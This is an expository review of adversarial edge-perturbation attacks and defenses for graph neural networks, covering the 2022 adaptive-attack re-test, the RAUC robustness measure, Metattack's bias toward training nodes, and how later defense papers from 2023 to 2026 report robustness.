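Pro-GNN took more trial and error to attack. At first, the altered graphs did damage only if the victim trained with the same random seed as the attacker's copy. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack. They also had to drop Pro-GNN's low-rank term during the search and start Meta-PGD from an altered graph that already worked against a GCN.

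The half hour and the three days are only for a first working version by a group with long experience of attacking GNNs, so they are a poor guide to what a newcomer would need. Mujkanovic and colleagues said the effort was hard to quantify, but that techniques used against one defense often carried over to the next. They think the developers of a new defense should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves.

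### Whether full knowledge is a fair assumption

Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledged that few real attackers have full knowledge of a model and its data. They assumed full knowledge anyway to get the tightest upper bound on robustness, which the original papers had made claims about. They added that a model that withstands such an attacker probably has fewer weaknesses for a weaker attacker to find.

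This answers the objection as far as the claim of robustness goes, but an organization choosing a defense may also want to know how much damage a partly informed attacker could do. The work on Pro-GNN shows that the attacker doesn't need the victim's random seed. The study's direct attacks otherwise assume complete knowledge, so it doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do who knows which defense is in use but lacks, for example, the labels of the test papers.

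The researchers also dropped Nettack's test of link counts, so the attacker was limited only by the number of changed edges. They argued that link counts are just one of many properties by which graphs differ, and that they carry little information about the papers' classes. Zügner and Günnemann had already found that Metattack is hardly weaker when it has to pass the test.

That argument is less convincing for GCN-SVD. Entezari and colleagues had defended the method by arguing that an attack on the strong patterns would be noticeable, and the adaptive attack adds edges to well-connected papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues replied that a defender without the clean graph may have no practical way to notice. They may be right, but they didn't test an attack on GCN-SVD that keeps link counts within Nettack's limit.

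### One score for all budgets

A defense may look good at one budget and poor at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues combined the results into a curve called the envelope. For each budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks had achieved. An attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller attack, so they also carried each low result forward to larger budgets, and the curve therefore never rises as the budget grows. The envelope also includes results on graphs computed against the other defenses, though these seldom changed it much.

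The researchers summarized each curve as one number, the area under it. This is simple for local attacks, which misled nearly all targets before the budget reached its maximum. Global attacks keep lowering accuracy as the budget grows, so the area depends on where the experimenter stops. To choose a stopping point, the researchers trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each paper from its words and ignores the links. They stopped measuring when the GNN's accuracy fell to the MLP's, because beyond that point the defender would do better to use the MLP.

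The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is the area between the envelope and the MLP's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. The researchers rescaled the area so that 0 means no better than the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy throughout.

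Suppose the MLP scores 60% and a defense scores 80% on the clean graph. Under a transfer attack, the defense's accuracy falls in a straight line to 60% at a budget of 10%, so the area between its curve and the MLP's accuracy is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. An adaptive attack lowers accuracy to 72% at a budget of 2% and to 60% at 6%, which reduces the area to (20 + 12)/2 × 2 + ½ × 12 × 4 = 56. If a perfect model stays at 100% up to a budget of 15%, its area is 40 × 15 = 600. Dividing by 600 gives the defense a score of 0.17 under the transfer attack and 0.09 under the adaptive one.

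The adaptive attack lowers RAUC by 44%, yet at a budget of 2% the two attacks differ by only four percentage points of accuracy, 76% against 72%. RAUC measures the advantage that the graph still provides, which is much smaller than total accuracy, so a modest change in accuracy can be a large relative change in RAUC.

The measure also penalizes a defense for losing accuracy on the unattacked graph. A model that ignored the links would resist every change to them but score zero.

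### The results

Adaptive attacks lowered these areas by 40% on average, with similar drops on both datasets. In 85% of cases, the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With only five splits, such a test can easily miss a small drop, so adapting the attack may also have made a difference in some of the remaining 15%.

The scores below are for Cora ML under global attack, with the edge changes computed on the model named in each row.

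| Model | RAUC, poisoning | RAUC, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (no defense) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GCN-SVD | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GRAND | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| GNNGuard | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Under evasion, three of the seven defenses did worse than the GCN, three were about level with it, and only Soft-Median-GDC was clearly ahead. Under poisoning, every model except GCN-SVD scored between 0.10 and 0.13. The GCN's 0.12 slightly overstates its robustness, because edges computed on Pro-GNN reduced its score to 0.10. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that, across both datasets and the whole range of budgets, almost half the defenses performed worse than an undefended GCN and most of the others made no meaningful difference.

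In 2019, Wu and colleagues left open how much damage an attacker could do by linking only papers that share a word. GCN-Jaccard's score shows that on this graph, such an attacker could make the filtered model slightly less robust than one with no filter.

GCN-SVD failed the re-test. On Cora ML, its accuracy fell to 24% under global poisoning with 2.5% of the edges changed, and to 9% under global evasion with 5% changed. With seven classes, random guessing would give about 14%. The Pro-GNN team had measured 78.4% for the same method on the stored Metattack graph with 5% of edges changed. Their split and settings were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 78% to 24% at half the budget. However, the re-test used a rank of 50, while Entezari and colleagues had found that a rank of 10 worked best against Nettack, so the exact accuracies don't apply to the original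 configuration.

GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage, though less than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora ML. Soft-Median-GDC's lead under global evasion, 0.29 against 0.21, is the largest in the table, but it disappears under poisoning. Three of the four people who ran the re-test had helped to develop this defense. They attacked it with gradients and lowered their earlier estimate of its robustness, but they didn't run the brute-force attack on it, because every trial would have required new PageRank weights. That attack was often the most effective local one against the other models, so Soft-Median-GDC's local scores may be less reliable than the rest.

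Defenses with higher clean accuracy also tended to have a higher RAUC, whereas more accurate image classifiers are often less robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues took this to mean that the models they tested did not trade accuracy for robustness to edge changes. But part of the relationship comes from how RAUC is calculated. A model that starts at 85% accuracy has more area above the MLP's accuracy curve than one that starts at 80%, even if both lose accuracy at the same rate.

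### What the 40% measures

Mujkanovic and colleagues also restated their main result, saying that the robustness reported in the original papers was roughly 40% too optimistic. This goes slightly further than what they measured. They compared two sets of attacks on the same models, using the same code and splits. One set used the GCN as its surrogate, and the other targeted each defense directly. The 40% is the average relative drop in area from the first set to the second, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. They didn't calculate it from the numbers printed in earlier papers.

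Applying the overstatement measured in the re-test to the original papers assumes that both used similar transfer attacks. This is reasonable for most of the seven defenses, since their developers had used Nettack, Metattack or similar attacks on a GCN. It is less reasonable for GCN-SVD and Soft-Median-GDC, whose developers had also tried adaptive attacks. The overstatement in any particular paper could be well above or below 40%.

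GCN-SVD's collapse accounts for only a small part of the average drop, according to a rough check on the global results for Cora ML. The check compares each defense's score in the table with its score on edges computed for the re-test's GCN. The average drop is a little over 40% for all seven defenses and about 36% without GCN-SVD. Only GNNGuard lost more than 60% in both settings. GRAND lost the least under poisoning, about 19%.

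The adaptive results are themselves upper bounds, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warned readers not to treat surviving accuracy as proof of robustness.

### Why the defenses and the GCN needed new settings

In early experiments, many defenses did badly with their published settings, which their developers had usually tuned against non-adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't want to dismiss a sound idea because of poor settings, so they searched for new ones that improved robustness to the adaptive attacks without lowering clean accuracy. This favored the defenses, because the new settings were tuned against attacks that the original developers had never seen.

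They tuned the GCN in the same way. Most of the seven defenses are a GCN with something added, so if only the defended version were tuned, some of its lead would come from the tuning rather than the defense. The search increased the GCN's hidden units from 16 to 64, doubled the penalty on large weights, and raised the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training, from 0.5 to 0.9.

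Such changes are not defenses, but they made the GCN substantially more robust. Earlier papers that compared a tuned defense with a GCN in its default settings may therefore have overstated the defense's benefit for a second reason, besides their choice of attack. The re-test's finding that many defenses fail to beat the GCN depends on both the adaptive attacks and the stronger baseline.

Most defenses improved as well. GNNGuard hardly improved, and neither did Soft-Median-GDC on Cora ML, where both kept their published settings. GRAND's default settings gave unsatisfactory clean accuracy, so the researchers have no before-and-after comparison for it. They chose all the settings on a single random split, and a search over several splits might have found better ones.

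The comparison with the GCN is still between upper bounds on robustness, and these may not be equally tight. Researchers had spent years developing attacks on the GCN, while the attacks on the defenses were new. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore expected the GCN's score to be closer to its true robustness, which would mean the comparison still favors the defenses.

### Larger graphs

The main experiments use two small citation networks in which most links join papers of the same class. The researchers explained that most of the seven defenses could not run on much larger graphs. They also noticed that the success of their attacks against a given defense depended on the dataset. Developers had designed most of the defenses using only these two networks, and the researchers asked whether robustness might be even worse on other datasets.

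The researchers also ran one test on arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 papers. GCN-Jaccard compares sets of words, but the papers in arXiv have continuous features, so they built an equivalent called Cosine-GCN that filters edges by cosine similarity. They attacked it with PR-BCD, using blocks of one million node pairs. The filter gave some protection against edge changes computed on an ordinary GCN, but the filtered model did slightly worse than the GCN when attacked directly. The pattern is the same as on the small graphs, but the test covers only one simple defense and one random seed.

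*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* later studied attacks on more datasets, including large graphs and heterophilic ones, in which links often join nodes of different classes. It draws on more than 446,000 experiments and criticizes earlier comparisons for using fixed settings, single splits or a narrow choice of target nodes. The 2022 re-test largely avoided those faults by tuning its models and using five splits and six groups of targets, but it was limited to two datasets. How the seven defenses would rank on large or heterophilic graphs is still uncertain, because the newer benchmark mainly compares attacks with one another.

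### Other defenses under adaptive attack

Hou, Feng and colleagues, from two other universities, repeated part of the experiment in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023). They ran adaptive local evasion attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer against several defenses from the re-test and two more models, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN. ElasticGNN is the elastic model that had come close to Pro-GNN on the Metattack graphs.

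Only the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN clearly beat the undefended GCN. This supports the Soft Median with results from a group that had no part in developing it. ElasticGNN kept an advantage under attacks aimed directly at it, at least for local evasion, which suggests that its earlier score did not come only from edges that were chosen to attack the GCN and transferred poorly.

Hou and colleagues traced the similar results to a common principle. A GCN in effect penalizes the squared difference between linked nodes, so the more a false neighbor differs from the target, the harder it pulls on it. The three more robust models penalize the plain distance, or something close to it, so a very unusual neighbor pulls no harder than a moderately unusual one, and a few false edges do less damage. But each false edge still pulls the target slightly away from the correct value, and the effects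 add up as the attacker adds more. At larger budgets all three models became less accurate than an MLP that ignores the graph.

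## 2022 to 2024: which parts of the protocol caused the overstatement

The 2022 re-test showed that ordinary tests overstate the robustness of defenses, but its average of 40% doesn't show how much each possible cause contributed. Experimenters computed the attacks on a GCN, so a defense could remove many of the false edges before they did any harm. The attacks may also have done a poor job of finding damaging changes, even against the GCN. Metattack puts nearly all its changes in one small part of the graph, which a defense can learn to protect. Many groups also designed and tuned their methods on the same few stored graphs. The evidence is strongest for the mismatch between the GCN and the defense, and weakest for the reuse of graphs.

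### Edges that the defense removes

In an invented example, an attacker adds 100 false edges chosen to damage a GCN, and the defense filters out 90 of them before training. The experimenter reports accuracy at a budget of 100, but the model trained on a graph with only 10 false edges. An attacker who knows the filter adds 100 edges that all pass it. On Cora, 100 edges are about 2% of the graph's edges, and 10 are about 0.2%.

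Each edge that passes the filter may do less harm than a freely chosen one. If each does half the damage, and the damage adds up, the informed attacker's 100 edges do as much harm as 50 freely chosen ones. The filter has then halved the damage from the attack, but in the ordinary test it appears to stop nine tenths of it.

To examine the mismatch, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest global attacks on Cora ML that they had computed for each of eight models, the GCN and the seven defenses, and applied them to every model under both poisoning and evasion. In 15 of the 16 cases, including all those with a defense, the attack designed for a model did the most damage to it. The exception was the undefended GCN under poisoning, where the attack designed for Pro-GNN did slightly more damage.

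The same experiment shows that the GCN was a poor choice of surrogate, because attacks computed on some of the other models, especially Pro-GNN, transferred well. When the researchers combined the attacks from two models, RGCN and Pro-GNN were the best or nearly the best pair for poisoning every model, and adding Soft-Median-GDC as a third helped only marginally. For evasion, no combination was clearly best. Better surrogates would therefore have exposed some of the overstatement without any attack designed for the defense, but not all of it, because GCN-SVD partly withstands the graphs computed for the other models and collapses only under its own.

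Each attack in this exchange had its own tuning, so the comparison changes several things at once. The Nettack experiments change fewer. Many defenses withstood Nettack in its usual form, and giving it the defended model's weights instead of the surrogate's rarely made it stronger. But it became much stronger once it avoided the edges that GCN-Jaccard deletes or that GCN-SVD suppresses. The budget and the greedy search were the same, so the improvement came from using the budget on edges that the defense doesn't remove or suppress. This is the most direct evidence for the mismatch, though it covers only two defenses and local attacks.

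The strongest attacks also changed different kinds of edges depending on the defense. Against GCN-SVD, they connected papers with very many links in central parts of the graph. Against GNNGuard, they connected papers with very similar features, and its similarity filter lets such links through. Deleting edges was unusually helpful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, but most changes were still additions for every model. Mujkanovic and colleagues concluded that no single altered graph is likely to defeat all defenses.

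Metattack graphs contain relatively few deletions, and not only because citation graphs are sparse. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran Metattack on an artificial graph with 300 nodes in two classes, linking every pair within a class, so that an attacker had about as many edges to delete as to add. At a perturbation rate of 10%, Metattack still added 2,087 edges and deleted only 163. Failing to handle deletions therefore does little harm to a defense's results on Metattack graphs.

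GCN-Jaccard's filter helped so little because there were evidently enough harmful pairs of papers with a word in common. Attacks on it had to link papers that share a word, yet their edges joined different classes as often as the edges used against a plain GCN. Against GCN-SVD, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, the attacks made more of their changes between papers of the same class, which suggests that these defenses do block some of the edges an attacker would prefer. These figures describe the strongest attacks the researchers found and can't be converted into shares of the 40%.

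To avoid this waste, an attacker needs to know only what kind of filter defenders commonly use, not the exact model. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) gives attackers who add new nodes the extra objective of keeping the graph's homophily close to its original level. Defenses that look for links between dissimilar nodes then have more trouble identifying the injected nodes.

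### Weak searches and the wrong objective

An attack can also be weak because it found a poor set of edges to flip, even against the GCN itself. The older attacks may have this problem because they search greedily, never reversing a flip, and because they measure damage with cross-entropy.

For evasion, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that PGD, which is not greedy, was nearly always the strongest global attack. The single-step FGA was weak against every model except GCN-SVD. For poisoning, abandoning the greedy search helped less. Their Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, but not against every model. With the Adam optimizer, Metattack did worse than reusing graphs from evasion attacks.

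Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the true class. Consider two papers in a problem with two classes. The model already misclassifies the first, with $p = 0.10$, and a flip that lowers this to 0.01 would raise cross-entropy by 2.30 without changing accuracy. The model classifies the second correctly, with $p = 0.55$, and a different flip that lowers this to 0.45 would produce a new error but raise cross-entropy by only 0.20. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first flip, even though only the second reduces accuracy.

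The probability margin is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus $p$. It rises by 0.18 for the misclassified paper and by 0.20 for the other paper, so an attack that maximizes it chooses the useful change. In the 2022 experiments, this margin and the tanh margin from 2021 gave stronger global attacks in almost all cases.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) compares PGD under two objectives. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended GCN after poisoning changes 5% of the edges. The margin loss here is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the score of the true class with that of the highest-scoring other class.

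| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 73.9% | 95.0% | 85.3% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 73.3% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| PGD, margin loss | 80.6% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 81.7% |
| Metattack | 76.9% | 65.9% | 76.6% | 76.4% |

PGD with cross-entropy barely lowered the GCN's accuracy on the three citation graphs. Switching to the margin loss lowered it by a further 2 to 5 points on every dataset. Metattack uses greedy search and cross-entropy, but it still did the most damage on all four datasets because it accounts for how each edge affects training.

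Li and colleagues (a different group from DeepRobust's) found that Metattack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 71.6% by changing 10% of edges. The same greedy search reduced it only to 82.8% when they kept the weights fixed after training on the clean graph. Changing Metattack's loss had no consistent effect. A margin loss made the attack about 2 points stronger on Citeseer and hardly changed it on Cora or PolBlogs. Cross-entropy restricted to correctly classified nodes weakened the attack on Cora but strengthened it on PolBlogs.

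There is thus good evidence that weak optimization is a problem for evasion and for PGD, and it is a smaller problem for graphs altered by Metattack. A poor search can make every model look more robust, including the undefended GCN, whereas under the surrogate mismatch, a filter that removes the attacker's edges makes only the defense look more robust.

The 40% figure includes only part of this effect, because the re-test's global transfer attacks were already better optimized than those in most papers. For local attacks, the re-test always used Nettack as the transfer attack, while its adaptive attacks included PGD and brute force. The local drop therefore reflects both the attacker's knowledge of the defense and a better search.

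### Changes concentrated around the training nodes

Later researchers found that Metattack's edges differ from genuine ones in where they lie relative to the training nodes, although Zügner and Günnemann had found no clear structural difference. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that when Metattack changes 20% of a graph's edges, it makes more changes between training nodes than there were originally edges between them.

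Li and colleagues counted the links Metattack changed on Cora, with the usual 10% of papers used for training. At a perturbation rate of 5%, it changed 13 links between two training papers, 238 between a training paper and another paper, and only 2 between papers outside the training set, although roughly 81% of the graph's original links are of that last kind. This averages about one changed link per training paper, compared with one for every nine other papers.

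Yoon and colleagues found the same on Citeseer, where an average of 0.5 of Metattack's about 183 changes joined two unlabeled papers. Three later attacks that also differentiate through training showed the same pattern.

The pattern comes from the second part of Metattack's gradient, which measures how an edge affects the weights during training. The surrogate's training error depends only on labeled papers, and its predictions for these depend on papers at most two links away, so an edge elsewhere hardly affects the weights. Yoon and colleagues measured both parts and found that the direct effect on predictions was about equally large throughout the graph, while the effect through training was much larger for edges that touch a labeled paper. When they removed the training part, the changes spread out, but the attack became much weaker.

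The two groups got different results for PGD. Its changes clustered around training papers in Li and colleagues' main test but not in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, probably because the attacker measured damage on different nodes. When Li and colleagues had PGD maximize errors on the training papers, almost all of its changes involved a training paper. When they had it maximize errors against predicted labels for the other papers, about three quarters of the changes involved no training papers.

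The position of the edges accounts for much of Metattack's strength. Information normally passes along an edge in both directions, but Li and colleagues made the false edges between training papers and other papers one-way. The attack was stronger than the original when only the training papers received false information, and much weaker when only the other papers did. They also built an attack that needs no gradients. It adds random edges between classes, choosing papers with few links and including at least one training paper in each edge. On Citeseer, this attack did about as much damage as Metattack and took 0.06 seconds at a 5% perturbation rate, compared with 129 seconds for Metattack.

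They attribute this to a shift between training and test data. The same number of false edges changes a small group of papers more than a large one, so when there are few training papers, the attacker does the most damage by distorting those. The model then learns from unusual neighborhoods and has to classify papers in normal ones. This also explains why Metattack's graphs do little harm under evasion.

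They measured how concentrated the attack was for different training sets by dividing each part of the graph's share of the changes by its share of the original edges. A score of 1 means the attack does not favor that part. On Cora, at a perturbation rate of 10%, the score for edges outside the training set was 0.007 with 10% of papers used for training, 0.90 with 50%, and 8.9 with 90%. Metattack lowered accuracy by 12, 4 and 14 points at those three training sizes. The pattern in the stored graphs is therefore partly a product of their data split. If half the papers had been used for training, a defense would have faced an attack spread over the whole graph.

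A defense can exploit the concentration of changed edges around training papers. Li and colleagues applied GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard only to the edges around those papers, and both became more accurate at every perturbation rate on Cora and Citeseer. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, GCN-Jaccard's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.5% and GNNGuard's from 74.9% to 78.5%.

They then designed a defense, STRG, around the pattern. It trains an ordinary neural network to label papers from their words alone. For each class, it selects the 80 papers with the most confident labels and trains a GCN on these instead of the original training set. Most of the selected papers have clean neighborhoods because Metattack did not change them. On a conventional chart for Citeseer, STRG looks almost completely robust, scoring 76.5% on the clean graph and 76.1% with 20% of edges changed, while the undefended GCN fell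 from 74.6% to 56.3%.

Li and colleagues acknowledged that STRG relies on this pattern but argued that an attacker who tries to avoid it will fail, because spreading the changes out makes them weak. Their evidence is that Metattack did little more damage to a GCN than random changes when it didn't know the data split, but that attack wasn't aimed at STRG. An attacker who knows the method could train the same network on the words, predict roughly which papers STRG will select, and put false edges around those. STRG selects 480 papers on Citeseer, more than twice the usual training set, so the attack would probably be weaker than on a GCN, though not necessarily harmless. The 76.1% shows that STRG works against Metattack, but its worst case is still unknown.

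Yoon and colleagues asked whether the narrow pattern also makes Metattack weaker than it could be. Their alternative, Metacon, makes a second copy of the graph with some edges removed at random. It then trains the surrogate to give each unlabeled paper similar predictions in both copies. One version also pushes the predictions for different papers apart. Another version needs less computation and gets a similar effect by keeping the predictions varied and the outputs for different classes uncorrelated. Because unlabeled papers contribute to the training error, edges between them can affect the surrogate's weights, so the attacker has a reason to consider those edges.

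The less computationally demanding version of Metacon lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy by more than Metattack did, with a difference of 1.6 points on Cora, 2.0 on Citeseer, 1.4 on PolBlogs and 0.7 on Cora ML. These gains are modest, and the one on Cora ML is smaller than the variation between runs. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon's settings by grid search but ran the other attacks with their published settings. Ignoring most of the graph therefore weakens Metattack only slightly against a GCN. The narrow pattern matters more because it lets a defense score well by repairing the neighborhoods of a tenth of the papers.

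### One split and one attacked graph

Everyone who uses DeepRobust's stored files for a given setting tests on the same split and the same attacked graph. Researchers who compare many designs on that graph will tend to choose the ones that happen to suit it. Suppose a group tries 20 variants of a defense, all with a true average accuracy of 75% over many splits and attacks. On any one attacked graph, each variant's score differs from its average by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If these differences are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 77.8% on average. Retraining that variant ten times on the same graph will still give about 77.8%, because the difference comes from the graph rather than from training. Other groups then have to beat that figure, and they run their own search on the same file.

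Using the validation papers to choose a defense's design doesn't remove the problem, because those papers are in the same attacked graph and the split never changes. The problem is especially likely to affect a defense's settings, which most developers had tuned against non-adaptive attacks.

Li and colleagues' results for Cora provide some suggestive evidence. They ran Metattack with DeepRobust's code and the same split proportions as the 2020 Pro-GNN paper, so their scores can be compared with the published ones.

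| Edges changed | GCN, 2020 | GCN, 2023 | GCN-Jaccard, 2020 | GCN-Jaccard, 2023 | Pro-GNN, 2020 | Pro-GNN, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.6% | 76.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 79.8% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 76.4% | 72.8% |
| 20% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 65.7% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 64.4% |

The GCN's scores differ by no more than about 1.3 points between the two evaluations, so the attacks were similarly strong. Pro-GNN scored 2.5 to 9 points lower than in its own paper. At the 20% rate, it went from 7.6 points ahead of GCN-Jaccard to 8.7 points behind.

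One would expect this reversal if Pro-GNN's design or settings had come to fit the stored graphs. But Li and colleagues used the default settings in Pro-GNN's code, while they tuned GCN-Jaccard's similarity threshold on the validation set. Different settings could produce the same reversal even if reusing the graphs had no effect, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

The 2022 re-test can't show whether reusing the stored graphs inflated the original scores either. Mujkanovic and colleagues computed new attacks on five splits for both sides of their comparison, so any advantage that a defense had gained from the stored graphs was absent from both. If reuse did inflate the original scores, that inflation came on top of the 40% overstatement they measured.

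Neither group measured the effect of reuse, so it is a plausible cause of unknown size. A simple experiment would be to take published defenses with their published settings, run Metattack again for many splits and random seeds, and compare the average accuracy with the score on the stored graph. A large drop would mean that the defenses had come to fit one particular file. They could still fit Metattack in general even if the drop were small, because every new graph would again have its false edges around the training papers. STRG would probably show only a small drop.

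## 2023 to 2026: how papers on defenses report robustness

After the re-test, Mujkanovic and colleagues released the altered graphs from their attacks as a "robustness unit test" and suggested that developers try any new defense on them first. They intended this test as a bare minimum before an adaptive attack, not as a replacement for one.

### The robustness unit test

The collection holds the strongest attacks the researchers found against each of the seven defenses and the GCN. It covers Cora ML and Citeseer, five data splits, both poisoning and evasion settings, and budgets of up to 15% of the edges. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 2,700 graphs. If every model contributed equally, that is about 17 graphs for each combination of model, dataset, split and setting.

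To run the test, a researcher measures the new defense's accuracy on each graph with its split, under the setting the graph was made for, either poisoning or evasion. They then compare the defense's lowest accuracy at each budget with the GCN's.

The result is again only an upper bound on robustness. Suppose the GCN's accuracy falls to 65% at a budget of 5%, and the developers of a new defense claim 75%. A score of 62% on any one of the graphs would disprove that claim without a new attack. If the defense's lowest score is 74%, its worst case could still be far lower, because none of the attacks that produced these graphs was designed to exploit this defense's weaknesses.

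Mujkanovic and colleagues illustrated the problem with GCN-SVD. If someone invented it today and ran the unit test without the graphs made against it, it would partly pass, even though it collapses under the attack designed for it. Any truly new defense is tested this way, because the collection can't contain graphs made against it.

The unit test is another fixed set of pre-perturbed graphs. It is much harder to pass than DeepRobust's forty files because it includes attacks that get past several kinds of filter and uses more than one data split. But both its datasets are small citation networks, and developers can still tune a defense to the test.

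Developers whose defense passes a test on ready-made attacked graphs should also attack it themselves. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend starting with low-effort attacks, such as reusing edges from an attack on a closely related model or running a brute-force search, and then using a gradient attack on the defense itself, first a fast version and then a stronger one. They argue that whoever proposes a defense has the burden of proving that it is robust.

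### Eight papers and their attacks

Eight papers from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of what researchers did next. Each proposes a more robust model or training method and reports its accuracy on graphs with altered edges. The three from 2023 are Li and colleagues' paper on STRG, Hou and colleagues' paper on unbiased aggregation, and the paper on a computer search for robust network designs.

Three more papers are from 2025. *β-GNN* (2025) combines a GNN with a model that ignores the links, and learns how much weight to give each model. *KCES* (2025) presents a defense that needs no training of its own, and *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a training method called PerturbEmbedding. The two papers from 2026 present GPromptShield and RGDM, a defense from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) that generates extra nodes.

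The table lists the attacks behind each paper's robustness results. The authors may have run other tests as well.

| Paper | Attacks | Aimed at the new defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | New Metattack graphs | No |
| Hou and colleagues, 2023 | Local evasion attacks on each model | Yes, in the main results |
| Robust architecture search, 2023 | Metattack, up to 25% of edges | No |
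| *β-GNN*, 2025 | Nettack with five changes per target, Metattack at 20% | No |
| *KCES*, 2025 | Random and global attacks at 25%, Nettack | No |
| *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation*, 2025 | Random edges, Metattack, PGD | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Metattack, Nettack, PGD; adaptive Metattack | Partly, with a short table in the main text and details in an appendix |
| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Metattack and three simpler attacks; unit test | No, although the main text calls the unit test adaptive |

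Several of these papers still use settings from 2020. KCES and RGDM are both tested against Nettack only on nodes with more than ten links, the same rule used for DeepRobust's stored Nettack graphs. DeepRobust also has ready-made files for both of β-GNN's settings, but the settings alone don't show whether β-GNN's developers used those files.

Papers often don't make clear which model an attack was computed on. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation* lists Metattack, PGD and the GNNs under test in its section on attacks, but no surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues had noticed the same omission in earlier papers. When developers wrote only that they used PGD, they almost certainly meant a transfer attack computed on a GCN. PGD works on any model with usable gradients, so the same code could have attacked the defense directly.

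The order in which papers place attack and defense also favors transfer attacks. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) defines an attack as a search against a model that may be a surrogate, and a pre-processing defense as a step that finds and removes suspicious structures in the resulting graph, so the attacker finishes before the defender begins. Defenses of this type are still appearing. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) estimates how well each edge withstands perturbation and prunes the graph accordingly. The natural test would be an attack that adds only edges with good scores.

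The results for KCES show a different weakness. The KCES paper reports that a GCN with KCES is as accurate under attack as on the clean graph, and sometimes more accurate. On Flickr, several competing methods also did better on the attacked graph than on the clean one, which the paper attributes to noisy edges in the original data. The paper takes the overall results as confirmation that the defense is effective.

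If a model scores 75% on the clean graph and 77% on the attacked one, the attack provides no information about the model's worst-case accuracy, because leaving the graph unchanged would have produced a lower score. A score above clean accuracy is therefore a reason to look for a stronger attack.

### RGDM: an adaptive test beside the usual one

RGDM leaves the attacker's edges in the graph and adds labeled artificial nodes to give the classifier more training data. It first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and neighborhood into a short vector and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder learns to ignore edges that look unreliable, and a penalty pushes the vectors toward low rank. A diffusion model then learns to turn random noise into such vectors for a chosen class. The autoencoder's decoder converts the new vectors into nodes with features and links to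 existing nodes, and a GNN trains on the enlarged graph.

On Citeseer, the method adds 785 edges. With Metattack at 25%, this lowers the ratio of changed edges to all edges from 25% to about 20.6%. Wang and colleagues say that this dilutes the attack but removes none of the false edges.

The main RGDM experiments attack the graph first and apply RGDM afterwards. In the detailed comparison for Metattack, the Cora accuracies of GCN, GAT, RGCN, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN match those in the 2020 Pro-GNN paper to the decimal place at all six perturbation rates. These 30 figures probably come from that paper or from a rerun on the stored graphs.

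Other entries in the same table look like mistakes. The Cora figures for two newer defenses, GraphBel and UAG, match the 2020 figures for Pro-GNN without its feature term and for GCN-Jaccard, again at every rate, so the columns are probably mislabeled. The error bars for RGDM are also doubtful. On Cora and Citeseer, the standard deviations for a GCN with RGDM are identical to those for RGCN at every rate, and the versions of RGDM built on two other models have the same standard deviations as UAG and GraphBel. Separate runs of different models would not agree to two decimals this often.

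A separate, more useful evaluation compares SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN, with and without RGDM on the same attacked graphs. With 25% of edges changed, RGDM raises accuracy by 1.3 points on Cora, 2.6 on Citeseer, 1.0 on PolBlogs and 1.4 on Pubmed. The gains have standard deviations of 0.3 or 0.4 points, and Wang and colleagues call them modest.

RGDM also raises SG-GSR's accuracy on clean graphs, by 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 2.6 points. Some of the gain under attack is therefore a general improvement in accuracy, and on Pubmed the gain is larger without an attack than with one. RGDM helps a plain GCN on Cora much more under attack, raising its accuracy from 47.5% to 61.4%, but this is still slightly below the 62.1% that the Pro-GNN team measured for a model that uses no links.

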